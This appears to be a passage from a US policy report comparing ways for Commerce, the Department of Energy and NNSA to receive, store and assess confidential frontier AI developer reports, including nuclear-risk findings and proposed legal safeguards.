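A developer would send NNSA any sign that one of its models could help someone make a nuclear weapon. The ATOMIC Act would have the laboratories look for such signs themselves, so Congress would need to add a duty on developers to report what they notice between tests. The duty would have to apply on suspicion alone, since companies can't confirm a model's answers themselves.

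NNSA officials and weapons scientists with Q clearances would read the findings. NNSA could pay from its own budget, since this work clearly serves its nuclear security mission. Conflicts of interest would be small, because the Department would learn little about training a better model from a list of worrying answers about warheads.

The arrangement could fail because it is narrow. NNSA might learn that a model had given a dangerous answer but not that the company expected to finish a much better model the following month. NNSA also couldn't order a company to delay a release, so the law would have to specify who could and how quickly NNSA must notify them.

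### Referrals from Commerce

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) already contains much of the legal authority for a referral system. Commerce would receive the bill's confidential risk summaries at least every three months, unless it and a developer agreed on another schedule. The risks include help with nuclear weapons that is not publicly available. Within Commerce, only staff with a specific need to know could read the summaries.

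Congress would have to require fuller reports and let Commerce show them to laboratory contractors. Without explicit permission, a Commerce official who sent a training method to Livermore might break the Trade Secrets Act. To bind the laboratory's staff, Congress could copy the FRONTIER Act's rule for private auditors, under which any subcontractor takes on the auditor's duties, including confidentiality and avoiding conflicts of interest.

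Commerce would pay the laboratories for their time. The *Homeland Security Act of 2002* set up a similar arrangement for the Department of Homeland Security, and lets the laboratories give that department's work the same priority as their other missions. The cost would be modest. If Commerce made 20 referrals a year and each took two scientists two weeks, the total would be 80 person-weeks, less than two full-time jobs.

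The larger difficulty is that Commerce would need some expertise to recognise which passages need an expert. The office responsible would also be new and very busy. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the office would have to write all its required rules and set up its reporting channels within 180 days of the bill's passage.

The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the same confidential reports, so dozens of state offices might hold copies. Their staff are not federal employees, so the Trade Secrets Act would not cover them. If Congress asked for fuller reports, it should keep training methods out of the copies that go to the states.

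An alternative is to refer questions to the National Security Agency. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, warns against putting an AI regulator in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, because legal restrictions, such as the rules on information about Americans, would make it hard for the regulator to deal with American companies. The same restrictions might complicate referrals to the NSA, though they have not stopped it from examining unreleased models. The paper lists the Department of Energy as a possible home for the regulator.

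### The joint testbeds

The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, shows how Congress might divide work between the Departments of Energy and Commerce. The Secretary of Energy and the head of NIST, which is part of Commerce, would jointly run a programme of AI testbeds. They could use classified testbeds at the national laboratories to look for hacking ability and for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The programme would end after seven years.

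The draft is only a partial example, because developers would volunteer their models and the testbeds would not collect regular reports. But it covers money and secrecy in some detail. Commerce could not spend the Department's money and would have to reimburse the Department for the use of its computers and experts. The Commerce Secretary could waive the reimbursement rule, but the draft does not specify who would then pay for a laboratory's time. The Secretary would also have to prevent the programme from duplicating the laboratories' existing work.

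The secrecy rules exempt a company's confidential information from public requests and let only the company and the programme's staff see it. Other agencies could receive only combined data that doesn't identify anyone. Read literally, these rules would stop a tester who found a dangerous model from telling the White House which company had built it. A law on development reports would need an exception for warnings.

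In July, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft.

### A reading room at a laboratory

A national laboratory could also serve mainly as a vault. The developer would send the ordinary part of each report to Commerce and deliver the most sensitive annexes, such as full descriptions of training methods, to the laboratory. Named analysts from Commerce would read the annexes there on isolated computers.

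The Census Bureau already does something similar when it lets outside researchers use confidential data on people and businesses. The researchers take an oath, work in secure rooms and face the same criminal penalties as Bureau staff. The staff check the researchers' results before anything leaves. The FRONTIER Act would let developers impose comparable rules on outside auditors, including requiring them to read material on the company's premises and limiting notes and copies.

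MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises an argument by Carly Tryens for using secure enclaves (protected computing environments) in audits of AI companies. Tryens describes them as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing, and urges policymakers to be ambitious in requiring deep access.

Congress would need to require the deposits and decide who could read them. It could charge developers a fee, as the FRONTIER Act does to cover the cost of registering them, or have Commerce pay the laboratory. IFP wants the Defense Department, intelligence agencies, Commerce's AI testing centre and contractor-run research centres to agree on ways to protect model weights and test those methods in a government facility. That facility might also be a good place for the annexes.

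Encryption could contain most of the conflict of interest. The developer would encrypt each annex before delivering it and give the key to Commerce, so the laboratory would store a file that its scientists could not open. An analyst would bring the key to the reading room. The laboratory's security staff would still control the computer used to open the file, so somebody independent should inspect that computer.

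The worst practical problem is distance. An analyst who has to fly to Tennessee or California to check one number may not bother, and the vault could go unused. A reading room at the Department's offices in Germantown, Maryland, would help, since NIST's main campus is a few miles away. The analysts would also need good software there, because comparing a year of training data by eye would be impractical.

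A vault creates a second copy of the company's best secrets, and that copy may not be necessary. The developer could keep the annex and give Commerce only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one word would produce a different hash, so an inspector who visited later could check that the company had not rewritten the annex. But the company could still delete the file or delay the visit. A vault is worth the extra risk mainly for information that the government might need in a hurry or from an uncooperative company.

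### A laboratory for Commerce

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a National AI Laboratory that would work for the Department of Commerce and be overseen by Commerce's AI testing centre. Like most of the Department of Energy's laboratories, it would be a federally funded research and development centre run by a contractor. It would develop ways to measure AI systems, look for security risks, and advise on standards and export controls. Reading confidential development reports would be an extra task.

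Commerce might not need a new law to create the laboratory. Federal procurement rules require a sponsor to show, among other things, that existing organisations can't meet the need and that it has enough expertise to judge the new centre's work. Supporters of the Department's laboratories could object that these already meet the need. Congress avoided much of this argument in 2002 by explicitly authorising the Department of Homeland Security to set up such centres, and it could do the same for Commerce. Congress would also have to require the reports and provide the money.

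The Federation describes a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff, which might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the full version to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

Even the prototype could cost more than Congress seems ready to give Commerce's existing AI testing centre. The bill to write the centre's role into law would authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million, then withdrew it. The Great American AI Act draft would give the centre $300 million over three years, also an average of $100 million a year, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

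Commerce officials and the laboratory's own staff would read the reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that such centres make good outside assessors because their agreements restrict other work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they assess. This is less true of the Department's laboratories, which use computing credits that AI companies have pledged to the Genesis Mission. The Federation also wants the Commerce laboratory to support exports of American AI, which would give its staff a reason to play down findings that could frighten foreign buyers. People who read the reports should therefore not work on exports.

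The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, supports the general model in its memo *Options for an AI Governance Entity*. It expects a small permanent staff backed by a contractor-run centre to have more lasting expertise and fewer conflicts of interest than a staff of visiting fellows. It is less optimistic about cost and staffing, doubting that the arrangement would save money overall and asking whether such a centre could attract good people for long.

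A new laboratory would also take about a year and a half to set up. It would reduce Commerce's dependence on the Department but not end it, because the Department would still have to answer nuclear questions.

### Following one report

Suppose a developer's quarterly report has three items:

- AI agents completed 60% of the research tasks that staff gave them, up from 45% in the previous quarter.
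- A new way to generate artificial training data cuts the cost of pretraining by 30%.
- With its safeguards switched off, an unreleased model gave detailed answers to 12 of 40 questions about weapon design, up from 3. Nobody at the company knows whether the answers are right.

The table shows what happens to these items under the three arrangements that use the Department, and under a fourth in which it receives the whole report.

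| Arrangement | Item | Who opens it | Who interprets it | Who gets any warning | Where it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear findings only | AI's share of research; training method | Nobody in government | Only the company | Nobody | Company |
| | Nuclear answers | NNSA | Weapons laboratories | White House, Commerce, developer | NNSA's classified network |
| Referrals from Commerce | AI's share of research | Commerce | Commerce's AI testing centre | White House, Congress | Commerce |
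| | Training method | Commerce | Commerce's AI testing centre, perhaps with a laboratory expert | White House and Congress, in outline | Commerce, perhaps with a copy at a laboratory |
| | Nuclear answers | Commerce, then NNSA | Weapons laboratories | White House, developer | Commerce and NNSA |
| Reading room | AI's share of research | Commerce | Commerce's AI testing centre, which checks task records on site | White House, Congress | Commerce, with task records in the vault |
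| | Training method | Named Commerce analysts, on site | The same analysts | White House and Congress, in outline | Vault |
| | Nuclear answers | Named Commerce analysts, then NNSA | Weapons laboratories | White House, developer | Vault and NNSA |
| Department alone | AI's share of research | Department officials | A newly hired AI team | White House and Congress, perhaps through the Secretary | Department's unclassified network |
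| | Training method | Department officials | The same AI team | White House and Congress, in outline | Department's most isolated unclassified system |
| | Nuclear answers | Department officials, then NNSA | Weapons laboratories | White House, developer | NNSA's classified network |

The share of research done by AI is probably the most important figure for judging whether AI development is speeding up, but it needs the least protection. OpenAI already publishes similar figures and argues that companies should have to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Interpreting the figure requires specialists in AI research rather than secure storage, and the Department would have to hire the same specialists that Commerce needs. Any warning might also pass through the officials who run Genesis.

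The case for a reading room is strongest for the training method. The White House needs to know that one company can now train models for 30% less, but not how it does so. An analyst could read the full description in the vault, ask the company's engineers whether the saving holds for larger models, and leave with a one-page conclusion. In the referral system, the description might be stored on computers at Commerce and a laboratory. If the Department received everything, it could store the method well, but the method would be in the same organisation as the Genesis teams that would most like to use it.

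The nuclear answers should always go straight to NNSA. If Commerce opens them first, an uncleared analyst might read Restricted Data without knowing it, and Commerce might then have to remove the report from its ordinary computers. If the answers sit in an encrypted annex, weeks could pass before anyone with the right knowledge sees them. A weapons scientist could judge 12 answers quickly. NNSA could then tell the company to block all 40 questions, without revealing to uncleared engineers which answers were correct.

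The Department would have one advantage as the sole recipient, because its analysts could see all three items together. The model went from 3 detailed answers to 12 in one quarter, and the company can now train the next model more cheaply. If the answers are correct, the danger may be growing faster than analysts would infer from the nuclear result alone. NNSA would miss this if it received only the answers.

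Commerce could close most of that gap by telling NNSA when the developer expects its next model and how much better it is likely to be. NNSA could use that warning without knowing the training method. The most practical arrangement is therefore for developers to report to Commerce but send nuclear outputs directly to NNSA, briefly notifying Commerce when they have done so. Congress could add a reading room later if Commerce found that companies were withholding their best methods or that it could not store those methods safely.

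### Conditions for a law

If the Department held any of this information, the law should let it use the information only to assess AI risks, enforce the reporting duty and prevent serious harm. The law should forbid the Department from using a company's methods in its own models or when negotiating to buy AI services. The law should also set a date for destroying each annex, perhaps after three years. Agencies can't normally destroy federal records without an approved schedule, and an old training method would have little value for oversight.

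People who read anything beyond the nuclear findings should not work on weapons or on the Department's AI programme, which already overlap. In June 2026 NNSA announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle it had developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing under the Genesis Mission (NNSA, 2026). The readers would need their own budget and managers, with legal protection like that of the Energy Information Administration, so that nobody in either programme could reward or punish them.

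The FRONTIER Act would give Congress a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about safety incidents. Congress needs more than that, because a committee can't ask a company the right questions if it doesn't know which company had the problem. The law should let named committees, including those that oversee Commerce and the Department, read the full reports in a secure room with a few cleared aides. It should also require a public summary, because a civilian host does not guarantee openness. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that the government is already censoring the work of NIST and its AI testing centre.

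Contractors' employees should face the same criminal penalties as federal staff for leaking a report, and should wait a year or two before joining a developer whose competitors' secrets they have read. The organisations that run the laboratories also need rules. The University of California, for example, helps to manage Livermore and Los Alamos and also does AI research with companies. The law should stop a contractor's managers from asking employees what they have learned from the reports, and let the government move the work to another laboratory if the managers do ask.
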